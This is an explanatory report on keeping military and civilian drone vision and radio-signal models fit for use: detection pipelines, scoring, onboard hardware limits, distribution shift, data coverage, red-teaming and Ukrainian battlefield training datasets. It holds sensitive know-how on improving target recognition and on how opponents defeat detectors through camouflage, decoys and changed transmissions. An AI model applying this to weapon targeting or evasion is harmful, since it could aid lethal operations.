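# Lifecycle management and red-teaming of AI models on small unmanned vehicles

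## Vision and radio models on small vehicles, and why they go out of date

Small unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground robots and boats that carry sensors and a computer but no crew. Armed forces, rescue services and companies use them to search terrain, inspect structures, watch traffic and find radio transmitters. Many carry machine-learning models that do part of this work. A vision model finds objects in camera or thermal images, draws a box around each and labels it, for example as "truck" or "person". A radio-signal model detects a transmission and identifies its type or source. Developers train both kinds of model by adjusting numerical weights until the model's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. The weights usually stay fixed after training, while locations, seasons, sensors and opponents keep changing. Lifecycle management means keeping the model fit for use despite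 these changes. It includes red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find out how it fails.

### From camera frame to decision

Exposure time, focus and vibration determine how much detail a drone's camera captures for later processing steps. Preprocessing software then scales each frame to the network's input size, often 640 by 640 pixels. Scaling a 1,920-pixel-wide Full-HD frame to that size shrinks a vehicle from 30 pixels long to 10.

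The detector, a neural network, returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software drops every box below a chosen confidence threshold, which is hard to set well. *FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) describes a system that finds people from the air and estimates their posture. Cluttered backgrounds often produced false boxes, and raising the threshold to remove them also removed boxes around real people who were far away.

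A tracker links the surviving boxes from frame to frame. It predicts where each object should appear next and matches new boxes to the predictions. This goes wrong when the drone itself turns sharply, so some trackers correct for camera motion. Others, according to *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026), match the confident boxes first and then use low-confidence ones to continue tracks that would otherwise break. The result goes either to an operator's screen, where the operator may recognise that a false box is only a rock, or to the autopilot, which steers by the box even if it is false.

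Farooq and colleagues timed their processing chain in flight on a quadrotor of up to 35 kg, much heavier than most small drones. Preprocessing took 0.5 milliseconds, detection 13 and posture estimation 6.5. Opening the camera's video stream took about 300 milliseconds, once at the start, so the network's speed alone is a poor guide to the speed of the whole chain.

### From radio wave to label

*Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (Al-Jarrah and Alsusa, 2026) describes a typical radio chain. The receiver tunes to a centre frequency, and its sampling rate determines how wide a band it covers. It shifts that band down to zero frequency and digitises it as I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record the wave's strength and phase. Software splits the stream into frames of 1,024 samples, each overlapping the last by half, and computes the power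 at each frequency in each frame. Placed side by side, these results form a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so the remaining task is image recognition.

Before the network classifies a signal, a separate score measures how far the signal lies from the training signals, and anything beyond a set limit counts as unknown. Without this step, the network would have to give an unfamiliar transmitter one of its existing labels. The network then determines whether the signal comes from a drone or a ground transmitter. Next, it identifies which of seven drone models or which broad class of ground transmitter sent the signal. Finally, it determines whether the drone is hovering or flying, or which waveform the ground transmitter uses. One weakness of the main training data is that the drone signals are real recordings while the ground signals come from simulation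 software, so a network could partly learn to tell recordings from simulations.

Other radio-signal models take raw I/Q samples as input. *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (Khan, Kulhandjian and Roy, 2025) describes both a raw-sample model and a spectrogram model for detecting military radar underneath 5G traffic. Using raw samples saves the time needed to compute a spectrogram. The spectrogram leaves out the phase, which Khan et al. consider safer when several parties share the data.

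### How testers score a detector

Testers compare the model's boxes with hand-drawn ones using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 40 pixels long and 20 high, and the model reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the intersection over union is 0.6. For an object only 8 pixels square, a sideways error of 2 pixels gives the same 0.6, which is one reason scores drop for distant objects.

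Suppose an image contains three vehicles, A, B and C, and the detector returns four boxes. Testers sort the boxes by confidence and count a box as correct if it overlaps a vehicle by at least 0.5.

| Box | Confidence | Overlap | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 with vehicle A | yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | none (a rock) | no | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
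| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 with vehicle B | yes | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0.30 | none (a shadow) | no | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

Precision is the share of reported targets that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that the model found. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, boxes 1 to 3 remain, and precision and recall are both 67%. At 0.9, only box 1 remains, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 33%. The detector misses vehicle C at every threshold because it returned no box for it.

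Average precision summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against recall. At each level of recall, it uses the highest precision found at that recall or higher. In the example, the first third of recall has a precision of 1, the next third has 2/3, and the last third is never reached, so the average precision is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.56. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over all object classes. A stricter version, used with the popular COCO collection of labelled photographs, also averages over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Under this version, box 3 stops counting above 0.60 and box 1 above 0.80, so the same output scores 0.30.

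A quoted mAP therefore means little without the overlap rule and the test images. In the traffic-monitoring review, YOLO11m, a medium-sized detector from the YOLO family, scored 46.3% under the 0.5 rule and 28.8% under the stricter one on VisDrone, a set of drone images from 14 Chinese cities. The same design scored 95.1% on overhead images of roads in Cyprus. The 46.3% on VisDrone averages scores that range from 83.0% for cars to 20.4% for bicycles.

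### What a small vehicle can carry

Electrical power sets the first limit. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2026) puts a standard drone at about half a metre across, with a total draw of 100 watts or more, and a nano-drone at about 10 centimetres and 5 watts. Onboard electronics get only 5 to 15% of that power, which is 5 to 15 watts on a 100-watt drone and less than one watt on a nano-drone.

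Tests on the Jetson Orin NX, an Nvidia onboard computer with power settings from 10 to 40 watts, show how limited power can force a vehicle to use a less accurate model. At 10 watts, *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* measured 11.5 frames per second for YOLO11m. A common minimum for flight below 30 km/h is 20 frames per second, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). The next smaller version, YOLO11s, runs at 24.5 frames per second at the same power but scores 41.6% on VisDrone, almost five points lower than YOLO11m. If the vehicle can supply 40 watts, YOLO11m reaches 29.5 frames per second.

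Heat makes these speeds unsteady because a hot processor lowers its clock rate. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report on civilian drone computing, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that the resulting irregular delays occur just when flight control has the least margin. Other software on the same board can also slow a model. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026), a position-estimating network on the Orin NX slowed from 5.5 to 4.7 results per second once the flight controller ran beside it. Running four copies in parallel raised the rate to about 10 per second, but each result then arrived about 0.4 seconds late, a delay that a bench test recording only frames per second would have missed.

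To fit a network into such a computer, engineers quantize it, storing its numbers at lower precision. Going from 32 bits to 8 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size and leaves each number only 256 possible values. In a step called calibration, engineers choose the range those values span, often by running about a thousand sample images through the network. Niculescu and colleagues quantized a nano-drone's network from 16 bits to 8 and kept its obstacle-detection accuracy at about 90%.

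Object detectors can fare worse. *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (Karimov, Imani and Kazakov, 2025) tested reduced-precision versions of five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on a desktop graphics card. Calibrated 8-bit conversion lowered the strict mAP by 7.2 points for the smallest model and 3.1 for the largest. Light image noise also hurt the 8-bit versions more. The smallest lost 29% of its score, compared with 25% at full precision. Calibrating on a mixture of clean and degraded images brought no consistent improvement. The 16-bit versions lost almost no accuracy and, by the researchers' timings, ran slightly faster than the 8-bit ones at every size. On that hardware, 8-bit conversion offered little benefit beyond a smaller file, though results may differ on a drone computer.

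Quantization can also fail outright. An 8-bit litter detector in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) loaded and ran without an error message but detected nothing, returning a class score of zero at each of 8,400 positions in the image. The experimenters did not find the cause. Testing only the original 32-bit network would not have revealed the failure.

Processing the data on a larger computer elsewhere would remove most of these limits, but the vehicle would then depend on a radio link. For nano-drones, Niculescu and colleagues list delays that keep the drone within a few tens of metres of its base, channel noise, eavesdropping, jamming (deliberate blocking of the signal), and the power the transmitter uses. Raw radio data take more bandwidth to send than most images. A receiver taking 50 million samples per second, the rate in Khan and colleagues'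 laboratory, produces 1.6 gigabits per second if each sample is a pair of 16-bit numbers. *Edge-Efficient Transformer for End-to-End RF Spectrum Monitoring* (2026) rejects remote processing because of delay, link load and privacy. Butler and colleagues write that much drone software assumes a perfect connection and rarely accounts for jamming or spoofing (sending false signals).

### General-purpose models on board

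The models described so far each do one narrow job. General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, could in principle interpret a whole scene and decide what to do next. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published in November 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, found that such systems still lack the capability and speed to match human drone operators. The large ones can make complex decisions but have not been shown to do so reliably in varying conditions, and they are too slow for many drone tasks. If hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before a system as capable as today's best fits on most drones. The estimate does not cover whether the system would work well on a drone.

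*Cloud to Edge* (2026) compares small computers that run language models on 5 to 25 watts with data-centre processors that can need 300 to 380 watts or more each. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports a closed trial by the company Scout AI in which middle-sized models, with around 10 billion parameters (weights), ran on a ground vehicle and its drones. These models are about 500 times the size of YOLO11m. At 8 bits per parameter, such a model fills 10 gigabytes, which leaves little room on a 16-gigabyte Orin NX. One successful run does not establish an error rate, and the company expected at least another year of development. For now, most of the evidence on testing and upkeep concerns narrow detectors and classifiers.

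### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that checks machine-learning data, treats it as something to plan for in any system with a long service life. Let X be the input, Y the correct label, P probabilities in the training data and Q probabilities in use. The joint probability factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y), and each form of shift changes one factor between P and Q.

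In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same: P(X) ≠ Q(X) but P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X). One case, of the kind DataEval describes, is a drone that flies in fog with a model trained on clear daytime images. *FlyPose* measures the effect of a change of viewpoint. A person detector trained on everyday photographs scored 60.8% on similar photographs, 10.4% on VisDrone's aerial images and 3.2% on aerial infrared images. Some of the drop occurs because people seen from the air are tiny, which makes the pictures harder. Adding aerial and thermal images to the training data raised the infrared score to 52.5%, so most of that loss came from the shift. The VisDrone score rose only to 21.1%.

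Label shift occurs when class frequencies change but each class looks the same, so P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) but P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y). It can greatly reduce precision without changing recall. For example, suppose a drone model sorts image crops into "truck" and "no truck", finds 90% of trucks and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other crops. In a test set of 500 trucks and 500 other crops, it reports 450 trucks correctly and 25 wrongly, a precision of 95%. Over countryside where one crop in a hundred shows a truck, 1,000 crops yield 9 correct reports and about 50 false ones. Precision falls to 15%, although the model's weights and recall are unchanged.

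In the remaining form, concept drift, the inputs look the same but their correct labels have changed (P(X) = Q(X) but P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X); DataEval's page misprints the ≠ as an equals sign). Suppose a drone's radio-signal model labels the control link of one commercial quadrotor as friendly, because only friendly units fly it. The opponent then buys the same type of quadrotor. The spectrograms have not changed, but the label is now wrong for some of them. Without new information, such as location, retraining on the same spectrograms cannot tell the two owners apart.

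Real events mix these forms. Winter changes the background and also how many vehicles are on the road.

The cause of a change in the input data matters as much as its form. Snow, a scratched lens or a new phone network changes the data without targeting the model's weaknesses, and testers can sample such conditions in advance to estimate an average error. An opponent who repaints vehicles, sets out decoys or changes a radio's transmission pattern can watch what works and do more of it. The inputs then drift towards the model's weak points, and an average over past data no longer predicts the error rate. An alarm for unfamiliar data does not distinguish these causes. Al-Jarrah and Alsusa note that an unknown signal may come from a hostile source, but a new consumer gadget would trigger the same alarm. Someone has to investigate whether the team needs more winter images or needs to reassess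 what the opponent has learned.

### The lifecycle as a loop

Drones that use machine learning still need people to modify and retrain their models for new or complex environments, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A programme that plans for this has ten stages.

| Stage | The work |
|---|---|
| Define | Write down the operating conditions: places, weather, distances, sensors, targets and opponents |
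| Collect | Gather and label data that cover those conditions |
| Train | Fit the model, quantize it and assemble the model package: weights, preprocessing code, settings and version record |
| Test | Measure accuracy and delay on the vehicle's own computer |
| Attack | Have a red team look for failures that an opponent could cause |
| Approve | Decide where and for what the model may work, or refuse it |
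| Install | Load the package and record which vehicle carries which version |
| Monitor | Compare incoming data and outputs with a reference set, using drift monitors, and investigate alarms |
| Retrain | Add new data, train again, and repeat the tests and attacks |
| Withdraw | Return the vehicle to an earlier package, or take the model out of use |

The order is not strict. After a failed test, the team may go back to collecting data, and an alarm in the field may show that the written operating conditions were too narrow from the start. The US Navy's work on its mine-hunting vehicles is one example of such a loop.

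A retrained model has to be tested again because it can lose old abilities while it gains new ones. When Farooq and colleagues trained their person detector further on VisDrone alone, its score on ordinary photographs fell from 60.8% to 21.3%. Putting ordinary photographs back into the training data restored it to 61.4%. A regression test, which is a fixed test of the old version's abilities, catches this kind of loss before installation.

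Butler and colleagues describe certification that relies on fixed requirements and tests while the models keep changing, so either deployment stalls or vehicles enter service with too little assurance. They propose approving particular combinations of use and context and revising the list as evidence comes in. A programme could then approve a detector for daytime road surveys in summer, for example, but withhold approval for use in snow until someone has tested it there.

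### What a red team adds

Steckler (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, urges the US Defense Department to invest in red-teaming and test environments. In red-teaming on small vehicles, a group plays the opponent and tries to make the model fail. The group follows agreed rules and has an agreed access level, which can range from no knowledge of the model to full knowledge of its weights. A blue team operates and defends the vehicle, and a neutral white team referees and scores the exercise. When attackers and defenders work together and share their findings as they go, practitioners call this a purple team.

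An ordinary test estimates how often the model errs on images or recordings drawn from its operating conditions. A red team searches for the worst cases and changes its approach after each attempt. A vision model with 95% recall on a representative test set may still miss one vehicle every time once somebody has worked out how to cover it. Ten red-team successes in ten hand-picked trials don't measure the error rate in ordinary conditions, so anyone deciding whether to field the model needs both results.

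Software penetration testers look for ways to gain access they should not have, such as a weak password or an unprotected port, and the owner can usually fix the weakness with a patch. Deceiving a vision model, by contrast, may require no break-in, since the camera records whatever is in front of it. The finding is how often the deception succeeds at certain distances, angles and light levels, and the remedy may be new training data, a second sensor or a narrower approval. The two kinds of work overlap where an attacker could alter the training data or replace the model package, and a red team that covers those routes needs software-security specialists.

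## Defining the operating conditions and collecting data that cover them

Before anyone can test a model, someone has to write down where it must work, what it must find and how many mistakes are tolerable. This statement of operating conditions sets the pass mark for later tests and determines which images the developers need. Much of data collection is finding out which of those images they lack.

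### From a mission to a testable statement

A testable mission statement defines in advance what counts as success, with numbers where possible. If the mission is only to "find vehicles in the valley", two testers could fly the same model over the same valley and disagree about whether a burnt-out car counts as a vehicle, or whether a miss at 600 metres counts as a failure.

The statement of operating conditions has to give distance as a number because distance determines how many pixels a vehicle covers. At a distance of d metres, a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view captures a strip 2 × d × tan 30° wide, or about 1.15 × d. At 250 metres the strip is 289 metres wide. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 4.5-metre car seen from the side is then about 30 pixels long, or 10 after preprocessing. At 500 metres it would be only 5 pixels long after preprocessing. The statement also has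 to name the lens, because a different lens changes these pixel counts.

The example below is for an unarmed quadrotor that searches the countryside for vehicles. The numbers are invented, but a tester could check each of them.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark vehicles on the operator's screen; the operator decides what to do next |
| Target classes | Cars, vans, trucks and tractors, at least half visible; wrecks and trailers do not count |
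| Distance and angle | 50 to 250 metres from the camera, which points 30 to 90 degrees below the horizon |
| Light | Full daylight, low sun and night |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, with or without snow on the ground; no fog |
| Background | Farmland, woodland edges and villages; no city centres |
| Sensor | One named camera unit with a daylight and a thermal channel, including its lens and software version |
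| Onboard computer | Jetson Orin NX at 10 watts, running the quantized model at 20 frames per second or more |
| Opponents | Drivers may park under trees or paint vehicles to match the ground |
| Misses | The model reports at least 90% of vehicles that stay in view for three seconds, in each combination of conditions tested |
| False alarms | No more than four per flight hour |

The limit on false alarms is stricter than it looks because the model processes 72,000 frames an hour at 20 frames per second, so one false box in every thousand frames would produce 72 false boxes an hour. The limit applies to objects rather than boxes, so a rock that triggers the model for ten seconds counts as one false alarm even if it produces 200 boxes. The statement uses alarms per hour instead of precision because label shift can change precision.

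The row on misses includes the words "in each combination" because a good average can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose 80% of the test vehicles stand on bare ground, where the model finds 98% of them, and the rest stand on snow, where it finds 58%. Overall recall is 90%, but the model misses 42% of the vehicles on snow, so the drone would be unreliable in winter.

A radio-signal model needs the same kind of statement, but with rows for the frequency bands, signal types, receiver and antenna, the weakest signal the model must detect relative to the noise, and the other transmitters likely to be active.

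Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 request for research proposals, describes how the US Navy's existing recognition software fails outside the conditions it was built for. The software suits a uniform seabed with little marine life. In coastal waters with a varied bottom and many animals, it cannot separate targets from clutter, and operators have to deal with the false alarms. When a bidder asked whether the sensors on the underwater vehicles would change, the Navy answered that they probably would. It added that it did not expect an algorithm to work on data it had not been trained on, and that it would evaluate each solution on the sensor type used in its training. This is a fair test of an algorithm, but a pass applies only to that type of sensor.

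### The Special Operations Command call

In 2025, US Special Operations Command gave industry a long list of requirements through SOFWERX, which hosts technology events with the command. The call, *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems*, begins by acknowledging that computer vision rarely performs as intended. The command wanted models that run on vehicles with limited computing power and can detect and classify objects at sea in daylight and infrared images.

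Vendors had to supply a diagram of the whole processing chain, state its speed and the model formats they supported, and estimate lifecycle costs. They had to explain how they built and labelled their datasets, what percentage of the training data was synthetic, and how the model coped with changes in weather, light and terrain. The command also asked how vendors would install new models over weak and interrupted radio links, protect the models against adversarial attacks, and let users see that a decision was correct.

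The call's only numerical pass mark was that precision, recall and F1 score should all exceed 85%. The F1 requirement is redundant because F1, calculated as 2PR / (P + R) from precision P and recall R, always lies between P and R. A more serious weakness is that the call does not specify the distance, target size, sea state, confidence threshold or overlap rule for the 85% mark. A vendor could reach it with close-up pictures of large ships in calm water.

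The command reduced this problem by planning its own evaluation. Selected vendors had to hand over their models and their training and test datasets, and the government team would measure missed detections, false alarms, confusion between classes, tracking errors and speed.

According to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event* (2025), the call drew 100 submissions. The command selected 12 to brief a panel of eight government representatives on 29 and 30 October 2025. It then gave the vendors more information so that they could adapt their models, and tested them. The final choice was due in early January 2026. The outcome notice contains no scores. The call specified a maritime environment, but the notice describes the aim as detection for all of the command's unmanned systems. Results at sea would be little guide to how well a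 model works on a ground robot in a wood.

The UK Ministry of Defence opened a similar competition, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, in September 2026 for models on land drones that work in a swarm. Suppliers first run their models on the same dataset, and the ministry judges the results rather than relying on written proposals alone. Later stages use more representative data and feedback from live exercises. The common dataset lets the ministry compare suppliers, which it could not do if they chose their own test images, but the ranking holds only for the conditions in that dataset.

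### Coverage tables and pairs of conditions

A team can compare its data with the statement by building a coverage table with one cell for each combination of conditions. The quadrotor example has three backgrounds, three kinds of light, two ground states (bare and snow-covered) and two distance bands (near, 50 to 150 metres, and far, 150 to 250 metres). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cells. Suppose the team has made eight flights, each in one combination, and labelled 7,540 vehicles.

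| Background and distance | Day, bare | Day, snow | Low sun, bare | Low sun, snow | Night, bare | Night, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, near | 2,400 | 310 | 420 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| Farmland, far | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woodland edge, near | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woodland edge, far | 350 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Village, near | 1,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Village, far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

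The dataset has no data in 28 of the 36 cells, although it sounds large and includes snow, night, villages and long distances. A simple checklist would not have revealed these gaps, because every condition appears somewhere in the dataset.

Pairs of conditions matter because two conditions that are harmless separately can cause errors together. A model may find a white van on snow at 100 metres and on bare soil at 200 metres, but lose it on snow at 200 metres, where the van covers few pixels and contrast is low. Low sun may cause no trouble over open fields, but at a woodland edge it casts long shadows across parked vehicles.

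Combinatorial coverage, borrowed from software testing, measures such gaps. It is the share of possible combinations of values from t different conditions that occur in the data. In the example, all 10 single values occur, so coverage for t = 1 is 100%. Of the 37 possible pairs, such as "village and night", 25 occur, or 68%. Coverage is 40% (24 of 60) for three conditions at a time and 22% (8 of 36) for all four.

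The pair figure is useful for planning because a single flight can fill several gaps. One flight at a woodland edge, in low sun, over snow and at long distance covers five missing pairs. Another over a village at night, with snow and at long distance, covers five more. The two remaining pairs, "woodland edge and night" and "village and low sun", need one flight each. Four flights therefore bring pair coverage to 100%, whereas filling every cell would take 28. Failures that need three conditions to coincide may still go unnoticed, so a team should add the full combinations it considers most dangerous or most common.

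*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and colleagues, 2021) adapts the measure to compare two datasets. It calculates the share of combinations found where the model will work that are absent from the training data. If the quadrotor's next job is to search snowy villages at long distance, by day and by night, the job contains nine pairs of conditions. The eight flights cover three, so six of the nine, or 67%, are new to the model. A team can calculate this before the mission if it has recorded the conditions for every frame. Flight logs supply the time, position, height and camera angle, but a person has to record whether there was snow.

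Full coverage does not prove that a model works. One flight on one morning fills a cell, even if it shows the same three vehicles 300 times. A condition that nobody thought to list, such as flooded fields, has no cell.

### Faults in the data and how they show

A drone that hovers for 20 seconds while filming at 30 frames per second records 600 nearly identical images. According to aria-ml's *DataEval*, the Pentagon-funded toolkit for checking datasets, such duplicates inflate benchmark scores and make a model fit a few repeated events instead of learning to handle new conditions. The toolkit converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and groups images whose embeddings are close together. Many large groups are a sign of repeated collection events, and the advice is to keep only one image from each group before training. If the similarity limit is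 too loose, the software may discard the one frame in which a truck begins to emerge from under a tree. Teams that test a tracker also need to keep some complete video, since a tracker works on consecutive frames.

Label errors affect both training and evaluation. If a labeller misses a vehicle in a test image, a model's correct detection of it is counted as a false alarm. The same omission in a training image trains the model to treat similar vehicles as background. Wrong class labels make it harder to distinguish similar classes, such as vans and trucks, and loosely drawn boxes lower the overlap score, especially for small objects.

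Even well-known datasets contain many such errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets of ten popular datasets. At that rate a perfect classifier would score about 96.7%, so a one-point lead between two good models may not show that one is better. To find errors, a team can list the images where a trained model confidently disagrees with the label and have a second person check them. Having two people independently label the same sample of images also shows how much humans agree on what is in them.

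A model can learn a background shortcut when the surroundings in its training images predict the label. If every truck in the training set stands on tarmac and every tractor in a field, the model can score well by recognising the ground. The fault appears when a tractor drives onto a road and the model labels it a truck. Testers can look for the shortcut earlier by covering the vehicle in an image and checking whether the model still reports a truck, or by adding the target class to the coverage table, where the cell for trucks in fields would be empty.

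Leakage means that information from the test set has reached the training set. The usual cause is a random split. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of all video frames to training and 20% to testing. For any test frame, the chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The model has then trained on nearly the same picture, with the same vehicle in the same spot, so its score partly measures memorisation. The problem can be worse in radio data. If consecutive frames share half their samples, a random split puts identical measurements in both sets.

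The remedy is to split the data by flight and by place, so that all frames from one flight, and all flights over one location, go into either the training set or the test set. Models can make many more errors at locations they were not trained on. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested models that identify animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. On whole images, the error rate roughly doubled when the pictures came from cameras at new locations. A drone's camera records more varied scenery than a fixed camera, so the increase may be smaller for drones, but a team can measure it only by testing over new locations.

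Splitting the data this way requires more flights. The eight flights in the example include only one over snow, so the model will be either untrained or untested on snow. Each important condition needs at least two flights, preferably more, over different places, since a result from one place may reflect that place's peculiarities.

All these faults arise by accident, but an opponent can also plant false examples in the data, and the checks described here may not find them.

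### Field, staged and synthetic images

One of three ways to fill empty cells is to use images from real operations. These have authentic clutter, sensor noise and behaviour, but the team cannot choose the conditions and often does not know what was actually in the scene. For example, if neither the crew nor the labeller noticed a vehicle hidden in a wood, the dataset records the wood as empty.

In a staged collection, the team parks known vehicles at surveyed positions and flies past at set distances and angles. The team knows where every vehicle is, even those hidden in the images, and can target particular combinations of operating conditions. But staging takes time and money, and a team with six trucks and one training area will soon have many images of the same trucks in the same place.

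Computer-generated images are the cheapest way to fill many cells. The software places each object, so the bounding boxes are exact, and the developer can add snow or low sun by changing a setting. However, the developer cannot know in advance whether a model trained on rendered snow will work in real snow.

In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), Tremblay, Prakash, Acuna and colleagues found that synthetic images improved a car detector when combined with real images, but were a poor replacement for them. They generated street scenes with random textures, lighting and stray objects, and tested the detector on real photographs taken from a car. Average precision was about 78% with synthetic training images alone, about 96% with real ones alone, and just over 98% when the detector was trained on synthetic images first and then on real ones.

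*Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) seems to contradict this. Its detector, trained only on images from a video game, beat one trained on real street photographs. But the real training photographs came from a different collection than the test images, and there were only about 3,000 of them, compared with 200,000 images in the largest game dataset. Real images from the wrong conditions can evidently be less useful than a large number of artificial ones. Both experiments used road scenes and older detectors, so the percentages do not apply to small vehicles seen from the air or in thermal images.

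A team can measure the effect of synthetic images for its own drone by training one model with them and one without, then comparing the two only on real images of the condition in question. Rendered snow, for example, can reduce the number of winter flights needed for training, but the team still needs some winter flights to collect test images.

### The Ukrainian battlefield datasets

The war in Ukraine is the largest known source of field imagery for military drones. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a nonprofit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022. Raw video has no labels, though, and labelling is the expensive part of preparing it for training.

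Ukraine's defence ministry offers labelled data through a platform called Avengers Labs, built by the team behind its DELTA battle-management system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* puts the dataset at 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. The UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* reports over 6 million object detections from daylight and thermal sensors. The two figures measure different things, since one frame can contain several objects.

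Access to Ukraine's battlefield data has widened during 2026. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian defence minister announced in March that allies could use the data to train drone software. Ukrainian companies can apply if they have no owners, managers or business in Russia, are under no sanctions and do not operate in occupied territory. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* announced an agreement on 24 August that made Britain the first foreign partner. A month later, Britain invited companies to compete for up to 12 places.

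None of these users receives the images. Yurii Myronenko of the Ukrainian ministry explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code and the platform runs it. Livingstone (2026) adds in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the ministry anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

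These precautions make sense, but they make the data harder to check. A developer who cannot browse the images has to rely on the platform to find duplicates, correct labels and split the data by flight and place. Counts for each cell of a coverage table would help such a developer more than the total of 5 million. Because of the delay, the data also lacks the newest camouflage and decoys at first.

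The Ukrainian ministry reports that a system trained on this dataset detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate or a breakdown by distance and weather. The total number of targets is also uncertain, because the count would leave out any vehicle that neither people nor software noticed.

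A separate collection comes from Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia. According to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026), it contains more than 500,000 hours of footage with labels for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground. It is available to approved users in Ukraine and in NATO countries, including the United States. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, says that it covers every weather condition and terrain type, and that simulation cannot match it. He has a commercial interest in these claims and offered no measurements to support them. Because he did not disclose where the footage came from, a buyer who trains a model on one Ukrainian collection and tests it on another cannot rule out that both contain the same flights, which would leak test data into the training set.

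Ukrainian footage cannot cover every terrain type, because Ukraine has no jungle, tropical desert or open ocean. The British announcement mentions hunting submarines in the North Atlantic as a possible task for drone swarms, and pictures of tanks will not help train a model for that. Even for land warfare, the footage shows only the vehicles, cameras and tactics of one war. It is also selective, because crews fly where they expect to find something. Empty countryside is therefore probably rarer in the video than it would be on a routine patrol, and a model trained on it could raise too many false alarms there. Flights that crews cancelled because of fog left no images, and jamming may have cut others short.

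### Learning from the people who use the model

The numbers in an operating-conditions statement depend on what users can tolerate. The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors, communications and computing, has been working with soldiers to find out what they can tolerate from its aided target recognition software. The software marks possible targets in a drone's video so that soldiers do not have to watch the screen for hours.

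*C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes a trial at Fort Irwin, California. The drone took off, flew to an assigned area, searched it and sent detections to the soldiers' existing handheld devices without further human control. A squad leader called the system a game changer and wanted to be able to choose which detected targets to act on.

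In 2026 the center worked with an operational unit to adapt the software to new missions, ExecutiveGov reports. The Army trains the models on images of targets from a range of environments so they can find hidden or camouflaged objects in poor conditions. To prepare for a planned live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, it is combining the software with another Army center's programs for coordinating several drones.

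Neither account includes a recall or false-alarm rate. Soldiers' feedback can't replace these rates, because soldiers will complain when they check a marked spot and find a rock, but they usually never learn that their drone flew past a vehicle without marking it. Their feedback is therefore a good guide to how many false alarms a squad will tolerate and which target classes it needs. Measuring misses requires vehicles in known positions, which a proving ground can provide. Tests at Yuma would fill the desert cells of a coverage table but leave the snow and woodland cells empty.

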